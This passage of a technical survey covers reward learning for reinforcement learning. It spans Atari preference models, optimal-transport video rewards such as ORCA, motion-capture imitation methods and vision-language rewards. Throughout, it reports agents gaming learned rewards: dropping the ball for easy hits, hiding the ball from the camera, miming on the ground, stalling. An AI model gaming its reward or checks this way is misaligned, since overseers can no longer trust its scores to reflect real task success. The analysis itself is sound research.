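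| Game | Tester's average | Tester's best | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
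| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

The policies surpassed the tester's best game in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, where the tester was relatively weak, and fell well short of it in the other six games. The reward model was only part of the reason, since training on the true score also failed to reach the tester's average in five of those six. The tester's Seaquest scores also show that T-REX, with 747 points, had surpassed only a beginner in that game.

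Training the agent to act like the tester helped in some games and hurt in others. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the term that favoured the tester's actions, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

Human annotators introduced errors of their own. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get a higher learned reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. These failures occurred even though the reward model was learning from new comparisons throughout.

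### Frozen and refitted reward models

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already tested some policies trained on comparisons collected only at the start. In Pong, such a policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless volleys. T-REX's frozen reward had a similar fault, as it favoured long games without a winner.

In a stricter test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best completed run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policies never did significantly better than the original ones, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. The policies had found loopholes in the learned reward, which Ibarz and colleagues attribute to imprecise timing. The model's reward totals were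 roughly right over 1,000 steps but less accurate over 25. When the model was refitted during training, annotators could mark such behaviour as bad once it became common. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models, although scores sometimes dropped temporarily during refitting.

A reward model can therefore guide one policy well and still fail to train another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied why in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using a simulated running robot. When they trained the original policy for longer between rounds of comparisons, it performed better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward performed worse. They suggest that the comparisons then covered mostly good behaviour and gave little guidance about the poor behaviour a new policy starts with. T-REX's frozen rewards often worked, perhaps because its demonstrations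 included a beginner's early games.

Refitting the reward model does not fully solve the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a small grid world in which an agent earns a reward for each tomato it waters. In most comparisons, the better rollout visited more squares with tomatoes. After 1,800 comparisons, the refitted model rewarded every step spent on such a square, so the policy stayed on one. Performance repeatedly fell and recovered as new comparisons arrived.

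New data can also be wrong. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests environments whose observed reward includes a bonus for hacking. A model that kept learning from that reward would learn the bonus, so the experimenters froze it after an initial phase. The frozen model was sufficient where the early data captured the true reward, but led to hacking and collapse where they did not. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which addresses demonstrators of mixed skill, instead keeps updating its scoring model with data collected during reinforcement learning. It criticizes T-REX and D-REX for optimizing a fixed reward in states the demonstrations never covered.

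## Following one video demonstration with optimal transport

The Atari reward models learned from rankings of a dozen games or from thousands of comparisons. A robot may have only one video of its task, with no record of the demonstrator's actions and nothing to rank the video against. Optimal transport compares two sets of points by finding the pairing with the smallest total distance. It can turn the video into a reward for every frame of a rollout, without human judgements or a learned reward model. However, robots trained on such rewards have learned to score well without doing the task. Huey and colleagues traced several of these failures to the way the pairing treats time, and designed a reward called ORCA to prevent them.

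### A reward for every frame

A frozen image-recognition network, usually ResNet50, turns each frame into a list of numbers. The cost c(t, j) is the distance between frame t of the rollout and frame j of the demonstration, typically one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. These costs form the cost matrix, which has a row for each of the rollout's T frames and a column for each of the demonstration's T′ frames.

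Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, describe such a pairing as moving piles of earth into holes. Each rollout frame is a pile of weight 1/T, and each demonstration frame is a hole that holds 1/T′. A transport plan μ specifies how much earth, μ(t, j), goes from pile t to hole j. The plan has to use up every pile and fill every hole, so each row of μ adds up to 1/T and each column to 1/T′. These fixed totals are the marginals. The optimal plan μ\* minimizes

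Σ c(t, j) μ(t, j) − εH(μ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of frames. H(μ) is the plan's entropy, which is higher when piles split among many holes, and ε sets how much it counts. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the entropy term makes the plan faster to compute, but that too large an ε blurs the pairing until the differences between frames disappear. The reward for frame t is then

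r(t) = −Σⱼ c(t, j) μ\*(t, j)

In a 100-frame rollout, a frame whose entire weight is matched to a demonstration frame at distance 0.3 gets a reward of −0.003. The rewards add up to minus the total transport cost, so their sum is never above zero.

Early in training, a policy often visits states that the demonstrator never visited. According to Zhu and colleagues, a discriminator can then tell the policy's states from the demonstrator's so easily that its output barely changes, which gives the policy little guidance. A transport cost is itself a worst case over many rewards, but it still shrinks as the gripper gets closer to where it should be.

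A frame's reward depends on the rest of the rollout. If an image appears more often in the rollout than in the demonstration, some copies have to be matched to different demonstration frames, so the same image earns a lower reward. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* that this can make reinforcement learning less stable.

### Greedy pairing, recorded data and real robots

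The optimal plan is also unknown until the rollout ends. Dadashi and colleagues therefore match each new state immediately to the nearest demonstration states that are not yet fully matched. Suppose the demonstration contains the positions 0 and 5 on a line, and the policy visits 2 and then 1. The greedy rule matches 2 to 0, which leaves 5 for 1, for a total distance of 2 + 4 = 6. The optimal plan matches 2 to 5 and 1 to 0, for a total of 3 + 1 = 4. The greedy total is never below the optimal one, so a policy that brings it to zero also has a transport cost of zero.

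This method compares states and actions rather than video frames. It trained a simulated humanoid using only every twentieth step of a single demonstration. The humanoid's average score was over 7,000 points, which corresponds to running, while 5,000 corresponds to standing. A newer method related to GAIL performed poorly on the same task despite an exhaustive search for good settings, but it needed less practice than the transport method on three of the other five tasks.

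*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used transport to add rewards to existing recordings, so that reinforcement learning could run on the recordings alone. Across nine datasets of simulated walking and running, rewards based on one demonstration gave a total score of 685.5, close to the 692.4 from the true rewards. A reward model trained to distinguish the demonstration from the other recordings gave 588.5. Almost all of the difference between the transport and learned rewards came from two datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot, and the learned reward scored higher on four of the nine. This is also an easy test for any reward, because the policy never produces new behaviour that could be scored wrongly.

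Real robots have produced new behaviour when trained on transport rewards. In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) gave each of three robots about a minute of demonstrations and at most 20 minutes of practice per task. A base policy copied the demonstrated actions, and a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning on transport rewards, added corrections. The robots averaged a 93% success rate across nine tasks, such as opening a door, flipping a bagel and inserting a key, with five or ten trials per task. A rival method that used a discriminator scored 0% on eight of the tasks and 40% on the ninth.

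Success depended on the feature map. The robot flipped the bagel in nine of ten trials when the features came from a network trained on the demonstrations, but never when they came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The policy and the reward used the same features, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two the ImageNet features hurt more. Haldar and colleagues also note that a keyhole takes up so little of the image that the features may miss it.

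### Good scores without the task

In one task from Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, the robot has to grasp a basketball and drop it in a basket. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found that a policy trained on transport rewards usually swept the ball out of the camera's view and then moved its empty gripper to the basket. The later frames looked much like the demonstration, because the arm was in the right place and only the ball was missing.

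During practice, the policy had sometimes lifted the ball but then dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. The poor match in those later frames outweighed the better match at the start, so the policy learned to avoid lifting. When the researchers cut the demonstration off after the grasp, the policy quickly learned to grasp using the same method.

The solution was to make the policy short-sighted at first. Once the policy can follow the first k steps of the demonstration, the method sets the discount factor to 0.2^(1/k), so a reward k steps ahead counts for a fifth as much as an immediate one. As k grows, later rewards count for more. This schedule had the highest final success rate on seven of nine tasks. It affects when the policy learns each part of the task, but the reward still ignores the order of the frames.

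Suppose a demonstration consists of three frames, A, B and C, in which a gripper moves from left to right. Let the distance be 1 between neighbouring frames and 2 between A and C. A policy that moves from right to left produces the rollout C, B, A, which has this cost matrix:

| Rollout frame | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shows C) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (shows B) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
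| 3 (shows A) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The optimal plan uses the three zeros, so the total transport cost is zero and every frame gets the highest possible reward. The reversed rollout therefore scores as well as a perfect copy. Because the plan matches frames without regard to their order, taking the lid off a jar could score as well as putting it on.

Dynamic time warping, an older method of aligning sequences, takes the order of frames into account. It matches the two first frames and the two last frames. In between, one frame can match several in a row, but the matching can't go backward. In the reversed rollout, C must match the demonstration's A at the start, and A must match its C at the end, so the smallest possible total distance is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4.

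However, time warping doesn't limit how many rollout frames can share one demonstration frame. A robot that reaches B and stays there matches perfectly until its last frame, which must be matched to C for a penalty of 1. The penalty is the same whether the robot waits for five frames or five hundred. Moving towards C could add a larger penalty if some frames along the way resemble neither B nor C. Huey and colleagues observed such stalling in a task where the robot had to pull a lever.

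Fu and colleagues kept the transport problem but added a time window. In their method, TemporalOT, rollout frame t can match only demonstration frames t − k to t + k. With k = 1, the C at the start of the reversed rollout can no longer match the C at the end of the demonstration, and the cost rises from 0 to 4 (giving each frame a weight of 1 instead of 1/3). With k = 2, the window covers the whole video and the cost falls back to 0.

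With two videos per task, TemporalOT succeeded 61.1% of the time on average across nine Meta-World tasks, compared with 27.8% for plain optimal transport. Training on the true reward, which was nonzero only when the robot solved the task, led to 20.8% success. A distance that gives some guidance at every step can therefore be easier to learn from than a correct reward that is almost always zero. But the true reward worked much better on the two tasks where the policy did learn from it, locking a door and opening a window.

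The window assumes that the robot and the demonstrator move at similar speeds, and the fixed marginals give each demonstration frame an equal share of the rollout. If the rollout has six frames, A, B and C are each matched to two of them. A robot that goes straight to C and stays there produces A, B, C, C, C, C. Two of its four C frames have to be matched to A or B, and the total cost is 3. A robot that moves slowly and never gets beyond B produces A, A, B, B, B, B, which costs 2, so it gets a better score even though it fails.

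### ORCA and ordered coverage

ORCA, short for ordered coverage alignment, gives credit for a demonstration frame only to the extent that the rollout has already covered the frames before it. It first converts each distance into a number between 0 and 1, P(t, j) = exp(−λ × distance), and treats this as the probability that the robot is at demonstration frame j at time t. With λ = 1, an identical frame gives 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.37 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. The coverage C(t, j) is the probability that the rollout has passed through the first j demonstration frames in order by time t:

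C(t, j) = the larger of P(t, j) · C(t, j − 1) and C(t − 1, j)

The term C(t − 1, j) preserves credit for earlier progress. The product P(t, j) · C(t, j − 1) is high only if the robot is at frame j now and has already covered everything before it. For the first demonstration frame, C(t, 1) is simply the best match so far. The reward at time t is

R(t) = C(t, T′ − 1) · P(t, T′)

This multiplies the coverage of all frames except the last by the robot's current match to the last one. To keep earning the full reward, the robot has to stay at the end of the task. In the example with three frames, the calculation goes as follows:

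| Rollout | t | Frame | C(t, 1) | C(t, 2) | P(t, 3) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 1 | A | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| | 2 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reversed | 1 | C | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| | 2 | B | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| | 3 | A | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The reversed rollout starts with a perfect match to the final frame but earns only 0.05 for it because it has not yet covered A and B. Its rewards total about 0.2, compared with 1.4 for the correct order.

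The next table compares the scores on six-frame rollouts. Under the strict window, the first two frames can match only A, the next two only B, and the last two only C.

| Rollout | Plain transport cost | Cost with strict window | Time-warping cost | ORCA reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C C C C (goes to C and stays) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4.4 |
| A A B B C C (equal time at each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| A B B B B C (waits at B) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
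| A A B B B B (never reaches C) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C C B B A A (reversed) | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 |

Only ORCA ranks the robot that finishes quickly above all the others. It can therefore reward a robot for being faster than its demonstrator, which a transport distance counts as an error. Rewarding speed would be a disadvantage in tasks where timing is part of the goal, such as a dance.

### Results with misaligned videos

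Huey and colleagues tested ten Meta-World tasks with one video each. They left the first fifth of every video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. A policy's return was the number of time steps it kept the task solved, divided by the same count for the demonstrator, so a return above 1 means the policy finished sooner than the demonstrator.

ORCA had an average return of 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for plain transport and 0.01 for time warping. A simple hand-written reward, which marked off each demonstration frame in turn once the robot came close enough to it, reached 0.16. Every method did badly at pushing a small cylinder to a target, and the researchers attribute this to the visual features. In further tests with videos at various speeds, when policies trained with ORCA failed, they usually followed the arm's general motion but missed details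 such as lining up the gripper with the object.

The ORCA policies had spent the first half of their training on TemporalOT's reward. Without this pretraining, the average return was almost the same, at 0.49. Pretraining mattered more when the videos ran at their original speed, raising ORCA's return from 0.33 to 0.57. Plain optimal transport, which ORCA was meant to improve on, reached 0.47 on those videos, so ORCA outperformed it only with pretraining.

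The task of picking up a stick and using it to push a bottle shows why. Without pretraining, the robot went straight for the bottle and left the stick behind, and its return was zero. Its arm started near the stick, so it received partial credit for the grasping frames and could then collect high coverage for the later ones. TemporalOT's reward, which favours equal time at each frame, didn't teach the robot to pick up the stick either, but it gave ORCA a better starting point. After both stages, the robot grasped the stick quickly and its return was 0.48.

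The second set of tests used a simulated humanoid that had to move its arms into a given pose while standing. Each video consisted of ten computer-generated frames between the starting and final poses, and the humanoid was too unstable to follow them at that pace. Policies trained with TemporalOT held the pose for an average of 6.55 out of 120 time steps. Policies pretrained with TemporalOT and then trained with ORCA averaged 43.3, while ORCA alone reached about 63. Pretraining lowered the score because the policy had learned almost nothing from TemporalOT. The paper's headline 6.6-fold improvement is relative to TemporalOT. Plain transport scored 14.67 on the same tasks, so the improvement over it is about threefold.

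These results also depended on information from outside the video. Standard image features were too noisy for the humanoid, so the researchers trained a network on 9,038 images to estimate the positions of its joints, and they added a hand-written reward for staying upright. When the humanoid began to fall, the images no longer resembled the training data, so the network estimated an upright pose and the falling humanoid received a high reward. The researchers fixed this by reducing the reward for images that a second network reconstructed poorly, a sign that they were unlike its training data.

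Under plain transport and time warping, a copy of the video always gets the best possible score, but training may not produce a copy. A policy can score equally well while differing from the video only in ways the distance ignores, as in the reversed rollout, or it can settle on a behaviour that is only a small distance from the video, as with the empty gripper.

Replacing the distance with a reward learned from videos may still leave problems with the order and pace of events. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) tests several such rewards on expert videos with shuffled or duplicated sections. VIPER was sensitive to shuffling, but its reward increased when frames were duplicated, which could encourage a robot to stall. Diffusion Reward changed little in either case.

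ORCA can also supply the comparisons that preference learning normally gets from people. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies* (Luu, Ton and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rank short clips of a robot's own attempts. Each clip is scored by how much ORCA's reward increases over the clip, because adding up the rewards would favour clips from late in a task. In the example with three frames, two frames of waiting at C total 2.0, while a clip that moves from B to C totals only 1.37. The increase is 0 for waiting and 0.95 for the move. The method compares each clip with several demonstrations and keeps the best result, so that a robot can follow one person's approach at the start of a task and another's at the end. On simulated manipulation tasks, policies trained on these preferences outperformed policies that had only imitated examples.

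## Simulated characters and humanoid robots: pose tracking against learned discriminators

The transport rewards for robot arms depended on image features, which could miss a keyhole or a ball. Motion capture avoids this problem by recording the pose of a human actor's whole body many times a second. The policy has to make a simulated character or a humanoid robot reproduce the motion without falling over. Researchers have used both distance and discriminators to score policies against the same recordings, which allows unusually direct comparisons.

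### DeepMimic and the distance to a clip

The usual distance reward comes from *DeepMimic* (2018). A clock, called the phase variable, runs from 0 at the start of a clip to 1 at the end. At each moment the reward compares the character with the frame for that phase:

r = 0.65 exp(−2E₁) + 0.1 exp(−0.1E₂) + 0.15 exp(−40E₃) + 0.1 exp(−10E₄)

Each E is a sum of squared differences, and a perfect match earns a reward of 1. E₁ covers joint rotations in radians, E₂ joint velocities in radians per second, E₃ the positions of the hands and feet in metres, and E₄ the position of the centre of mass in metres.

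Suppose everything matches except one shoulder, which is off by 0.5 radians (29 degrees) and puts the hand about 25 cm from its target. The pose term is exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and the hand term is exp(−2.5) = 0.08, so the reward is 0.65 × 0.61 + 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.61. A shoulder error of 1 radian lowers the reward to 0.29, and an error of 2 radians lowers it to 0.20.

Partial credit of this kind led to two failures. In one, some characters fell over and mimed the motion while lying on the ground. To prevent this, each attempt ended, with no further reward, as soon as the torso or head touched the ground. Without this rule, the average score for a backflip was 0.38 instead of 0.79.

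The other failure occurred when every attempt started from the same frame. The character never learned the backflip and made a small backward hop instead. It still scored 0.73, so the failure would not have been obvious from the score alone. Starting attempts at random frames of the clip, including frames in mid-air, solved the problem.

Copying a clip is also not enough when the task varies. A policy that only imitated a baseball pitch hit a randomly placed target in 5% of trials. A policy trained only to hit the target succeeded in 93%, but ran towards the target with the ball instead of throwing it. A policy trained on both rewards threw the ball and hit the target in 75% of trials.

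### AMP and short transitions

*AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors, does without the clock. Its discriminator D receives the features of two consecutive frames, including joint rotations, velocities and the positions of the hands and feet. It learns to output 1 for pairs from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the policy. The reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The policy receives the full reward of 1 when the discriminator outputs 1, 0.75 when it outputs 0, and nothing when it outputs −1 or less. As in GAIL, the discriminator keeps learning while the policy trains. Half of the total reward comes from the task.

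Because a transition from any clip can score well, the policy can combine clips. One experiment used 56 clips of eight actors, totalling 434 seconds, to train a character to move at a commanded speed. The character walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at 2.5 and ran at 4.5, without being told which clip to use at which speed. It earned 90% of the maximum task reward. When trained on walking clips alone, it never learned to run and earned 46%. The policy can also produce new movements. In another experiment, a character that fell forward tucked into a roll that was not in any clip.

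AMP copies individual clips less accurately than tracking does. Tracking had lower pose error on 18 of 20 clips of a humanoid, a dinosaur and a dog, even after time warping aligned the motions. When AMP's character had to learn a front flip, it shuffled forward instead to avoid falling, much as the robot arm in the basketball task learned to leave the ball behind. Without velocities in the discriminator's input, a character that should have rolled held a fixed pose on the ground.

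### ADD and the MimicKit comparison

Like DeepMimic, adversarial differential discriminators (ADD) compare the character with the clip at the same moment, but they learn how to weight the errors. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026), which uses the method, gives the reward as −log(1 − D(Δ)), where Δ is the clip's current features minus the character's. The discriminator learns to separate a difference of zero from the differences that the policy produces. If the arms match the clip and the feet don't, only the feet distinguish the two, so errors in the feet should start to reduce the reward more. ADD's score is therefore a distance to the clip with weights that change during training.

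Peng (2025), a co-author of all three methods, compared them on 11 clips in *MimicKit*. The table gives the average and spread of the position error, in metres, over five training runs for six of the clips.

| Clip | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 ± 0.021 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| Run | 0.163 ± 0.008 | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.165 ± 0.017 |
| Roll | 0.141 ± 0.031 | 0.115 ± 0.132 | 0.152 ± 0.005 |
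| Spinkick | 0.064 ± 0.010 | 0.078 ± 0.062 | 0.025 ± 0.000 |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 ± 0.006 | 0.144 ± 0.153 | 0.017 ± 0.000 |
| Backflip | 0.267 ± 0.015 | 0.111 ± 0.054 | 0.062 ± 0.001 |

DeepMimic had the lowest error on five of the 11 clips, ADD on another five, and they tied on walking. ADD's main advantage was consistency. On the cartwheel, the spread in DeepMimic's error was larger than its average error, which suggests that some training runs learned the motion and others failed. On the running clip, ADD matched the joint velocities better than DeepMimic but had a much larger position error, so its character probably moved correctly while drifting away from the recorded path.

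The comparison puts AMP at a disadvantage because the error measures how far the character is from the clip at the same moment, so an AMP character that walks well but half a step ahead gets a poor result. *AMP* aligned the motions before measuring the error and ignored the character's position in the world, and it reported an error of only 0.030 for walking. Peng also notes that AMP can reproduce the general behaviour without following the clip precisely.

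The tracking methods also had a handicap. They normally end an attempt when the pose strays too far from the clip, but Peng turned this rule off because AMP has no current frame to compare with. According to Peng, the rule generally makes tracking much more accurate and more consistent between runs. ADD's advantage over DeepMimic may therefore be smaller in normal use. The rule doesn't change the reward formula, but it stops a character from earning partial reward for a safe motion that is far from the right one.

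### Saturation and mode collapse

Li, Hutter and Krause (2025) argue in *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* that the choice between distance rewards and discriminators should depend on the task. Distance rewards give detailed feedback on every frame, and a designer can check which feature lowered the score, but someone has to choose the features and weights. Basic versions also treat each clip as a separate target, which can make transitions between motions abrupt, and they leave the policy little room to depart from a clip when the task requires it. Discriminators compare windows of two to eight frames, so they can use large, unsorted collections of clips. Their typical problems are saturation and mode collapse.

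Saturation, the problem Zhu and colleagues described, occurs early in training when the discriminator distinguishes the policy's motion from the demonstrations too easily to guide the policy. With the reward −log(1 − D), raising D from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds less than 0.001 to the reward, even though the estimated probability that the motion is real has risen tenfold. One remedy is a Wasserstein-style discriminator, which is trained to widen the gap between its average scores for the demonstrations and for the policy's motion instead of estimating a probability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, used one to train a real humanoid that ran at up to 2 metres per second. Before training, they repaired the recordings and discarded those that the robot could not physically follow.

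In mode collapse, the policy learns only a few of the recorded behaviours. Every short transition can look right even when whole types of movement are missing. Many researchers therefore give the policy a label or a learned code for the motion they want. Distance rewards can have the same problem. One version of DeepMimic rewarded the character for matching whichever clip was closest at each moment. When the clips were as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy sometimes learned only some of them.

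### PDM: a second policy as the exemplar

Saturation can also come from the recordings. When software transfers human motion to a robot's joints, the feet may slide or sink into the floor. A discriminator can identify the recordings by these errors, which the robot can't reproduce however well it moves. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes what the discriminator compares. Its method, parallel-policy distribution matching, trains two policies at once. One tracks the clip with a distance reward like DeepMimic's. The other performs the task and earns an extra reward when the discriminator can't distinguish its motion from the tracking policy's. Both policies' motions obey the simulator's physics, and the discriminator's reference motions change as the tracking policy improves.

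PDM followed the recording more accurately than AMP on seven of 12 clips. A simpler alternative, which recorded a finished tracking policy once and used the result as fixed exemplars, was more accurate than AMP on six clips and the most accurate of the three on cartwheels and kick combinations. PDM had the smallest gap between the discriminator's average outputs for exemplars and policy on all 12 clips, but each method had its own discriminator, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gap as a loose comparison.

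Another experiment, on a running clip, suggests why the gap was small. Zhang and colleagues froze a trained tracking policy and varied the random noise in its actions. Without noise, the discriminator could soon tell the two policies apart, as in AMP, even though both were now subject to the same physics. When the tracking policy had as much noise as the task policy, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.69, the value for random guessing. The result was similar when the tracking policy was still learning, so the noise mattered more than updating the exemplars. However, the task policy followed the clip most accurately at a lower noise level, where the two policies were easier to distinguish.

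A discriminator's reward can stay the same while both policies fail. In another test, Zhang and colleagues gradually replaced the tracking policy's distance reward with a reward for resembling the task policy. Once the distance reward was gone, neither policy could do its task, but the tracking policy's reward from the discriminator was still about 0.69. The discriminator measured only whether the policies resembled each other, and no remaining reward compared either of them with the human recording.

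PDM's benefit over AMP was clearer on harder tasks with simple task rewards. A real humanoid trained with PDM climbed a 0.56-metre platform without sensing its height. The recorded demonstration showed a 0.40-metre climb, although training had included platforms of up to 0.8 metres. AMP did not learn to climb even in simulation. A character trained with AMP to stand up from the floor got stuck with its head supporting its body.

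### FMP: a frozen model of human motion

AMP and PDM train a discriminator alongside each new policy. Another approach is to train a generative model of human motion on the recordings once and then freeze it. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes one such method, the score-matching motion prior (SMP). It adds noise to a short stretch of the policy's motion, has the frozen model predict the noise, and gives a higher reward for a smaller prediction error.

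Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *FMP*, use a frozen model to produce a target for the policy to track. Their flow-matching motion prior works in four steps:

1. Take the last ten frames of the robot's motion, which cover 0.2 seconds.
2. Mix them with random noise, as τ × motion + (1 − τ) × noise.
3. Use the model to remove the noise, which produces a similar but more natural motion.
4. Reward the robot according to how close its own motion is to the result.

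The reward has the same form as DeepMimic's but doesn't require a particular clip or a clock. The setting τ determines how much of the robot's own motion is kept in the target. The target is almost identical to what the robot just did when τ is near 1, so any motion would score well, and is unrelated to the robot's current movement when τ is near 0. Cheng and colleagues used values between 0.4 and 0.8.

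They also tested the effect of freezing a discriminator. In two walking and running tasks, the robot had to reach a goal or follow steering commands. The table gives the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of features in two sets of motion. A value of 1 means the policy's motion is as close to the recordings as one part of the recordings is to another.

| Motion reward | Goal reaching | Steering |
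|---|---|---|
| None | 233 ± 39 | 193 ± 14 |
| AMP, refitted during training | 1.91 ± 0.69 | 2.24 ± 0.12 |
| AMP, frozen after training on the other task | 316 ± 207 | 253 ± 115 |
| SMP, frozen | 5.84 ± 0.83 | 4.11 ± 0.19 |
| FMP, frozen | 5.42 ± 0.50 | 4.04 ± 0.16 |

All the policies completed their tasks about equally well. The refitted discriminator produced the most natural motion, but the frozen one was no better than having no motion reward. This may be because data from late in training contain little of the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with, which is the explanation McKinney and colleagues gave for frozen reward models. The test changed the task as well as the policy, so it doesn't isolate this cause. SMP and FMP may still have worked when frozen because they learned only from recordings, not from the mistakes of an earlier policy.

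Freezing the model doesn't protect features left out of the reward. When Cheng and colleagues applied FMP's reward only to the legs, the robot still reached its goals, but the Fréchet distance for its upper body rose from 17 to 735.

A robot can also move naturally and still fail at the task. In a tennis experiment, AMP's motion was fairly close to the recordings (a distance of 9.0), but the robot hit only 3% of balls. FMP without information about the ball hit 7%. When the researchers told the models where and when the racket should meet the ball, FMP hit 81%, SMP 80% and AMP 59%. AMP's motion was still the closest to the recordings, at 5.6 compared with 14.5 for FMP.

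FMP did not eliminate mode collapse either. Its target starts from the robot's own motion, so it tends to reinforce the stroke the robot already plays. Some policies favored the forehand and rarely played the backhand when commanded to. Cheng and colleagues measured the imbalance on a scale from 0, when the robot plays both strokes equally well, to 1, when it plays only one. The average imbalance rose from 0.24 at τ = 0.2 to 0.73 at τ = 0.8.

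## Robot and game tasks scored by vision-language models

Motion capture supplies a target for every frame, but most robot tasks have no such recordings. It is much easier to write a sentence like "open the middle drawer." Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images or videos paired with text, can turn that sentence into a reward. The reward is either the similarity between the model's embeddings of the sentence and the images, or, for models that answer questions about a video, the answer itself.

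### Similarity to a sentence or a video

CLIP, a widely used model of the first type, has one encoder for images, f, and one for text, g. Its training on captioned images from the internet places an image and its caption close together in the same space. The reward for a camera image o and a goal description l is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

r = f(o) · g(l) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖g(l)‖)

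*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) taught a simulated humanoid most of the tasks attempted using only CLIP rewards based on short text prompts. Transport rewards also use image embeddings, but they compare images with other images rather than with text.

*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of reward, with either a sentence or a demonstration as the target. A video-and-language model embeds 32 frames of the robot's attempt, and the robot receives one reward at the end.

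Similarity to a description is a looser target than similarity to a demonstration. The phrase "robot closing green drawer" fits a gentle push as well as a slam, while a video also specifies the path and the speed. When the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist while opening a hinged cabinet, the policy learned to twirl it too, and though it missed the handle, it opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Policies trained on sentences learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button. On harder tasks, policies trained on sentences or on videos from other settings sometimes reached the object but didn't finish the task. Sontakke and colleagues also used the true reward to pick the best version of each policy, which would not be possible on most real robots.

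A sentence also lacks an exemplar's known maximum score. Nobody knows which image is most similar to it, so a policy can keep searching for a higher score. *RoboCLIP* has no such maximum even for videos, because it doesn't divide by the lengths of the embeddings. Doubling an embedding's length without changing its direction doubles the reward. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found that these scores differed by up to three orders of magnitude between successful videos of the same task.

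### A similarity reward that worked

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents using only rewards from a frozen CLIP model. In a simulated house, the agents had to find objects, lift them or place them next to other objects. On an emulated Android phone, they had to open apps.

The reward was not the raw cosine. The researchers compared each image with the goal and a set of other possible goals, and converted the similarities into probabilities:

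p(goal) = exp(cos(image, goal)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(image, other goal)/τ)

The sum includes the goal itself, and τ controls how strongly small differences count. If the cosines are 0.30 for the correct goal and 0.25 and 0.20 for two others, the correct goal gets a probability of 0.92 at τ = 0.02. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends at the first reward of 1.

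The true reward rose along with CLIP's reward, although a gap remained. Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking "within the training budget", which leaves open whether longer training would have caused it. Larger CLIP models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged recorded behaviour more accurately and produced better agents. Prompts that described a successful screen worked better than commands to open the app.

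### Cosine scores on longer tasks

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports much worse results on longer tasks. The tasks came from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the 2D survival game Crafter, and Minigrid, where an agent has to visit objects in a given order. An expert walkthrough divided each task into instructions. The agent earned the game's own reward plus the cosine similarity between its recent behaviour and the current instruction, up to a cap for each instruction.

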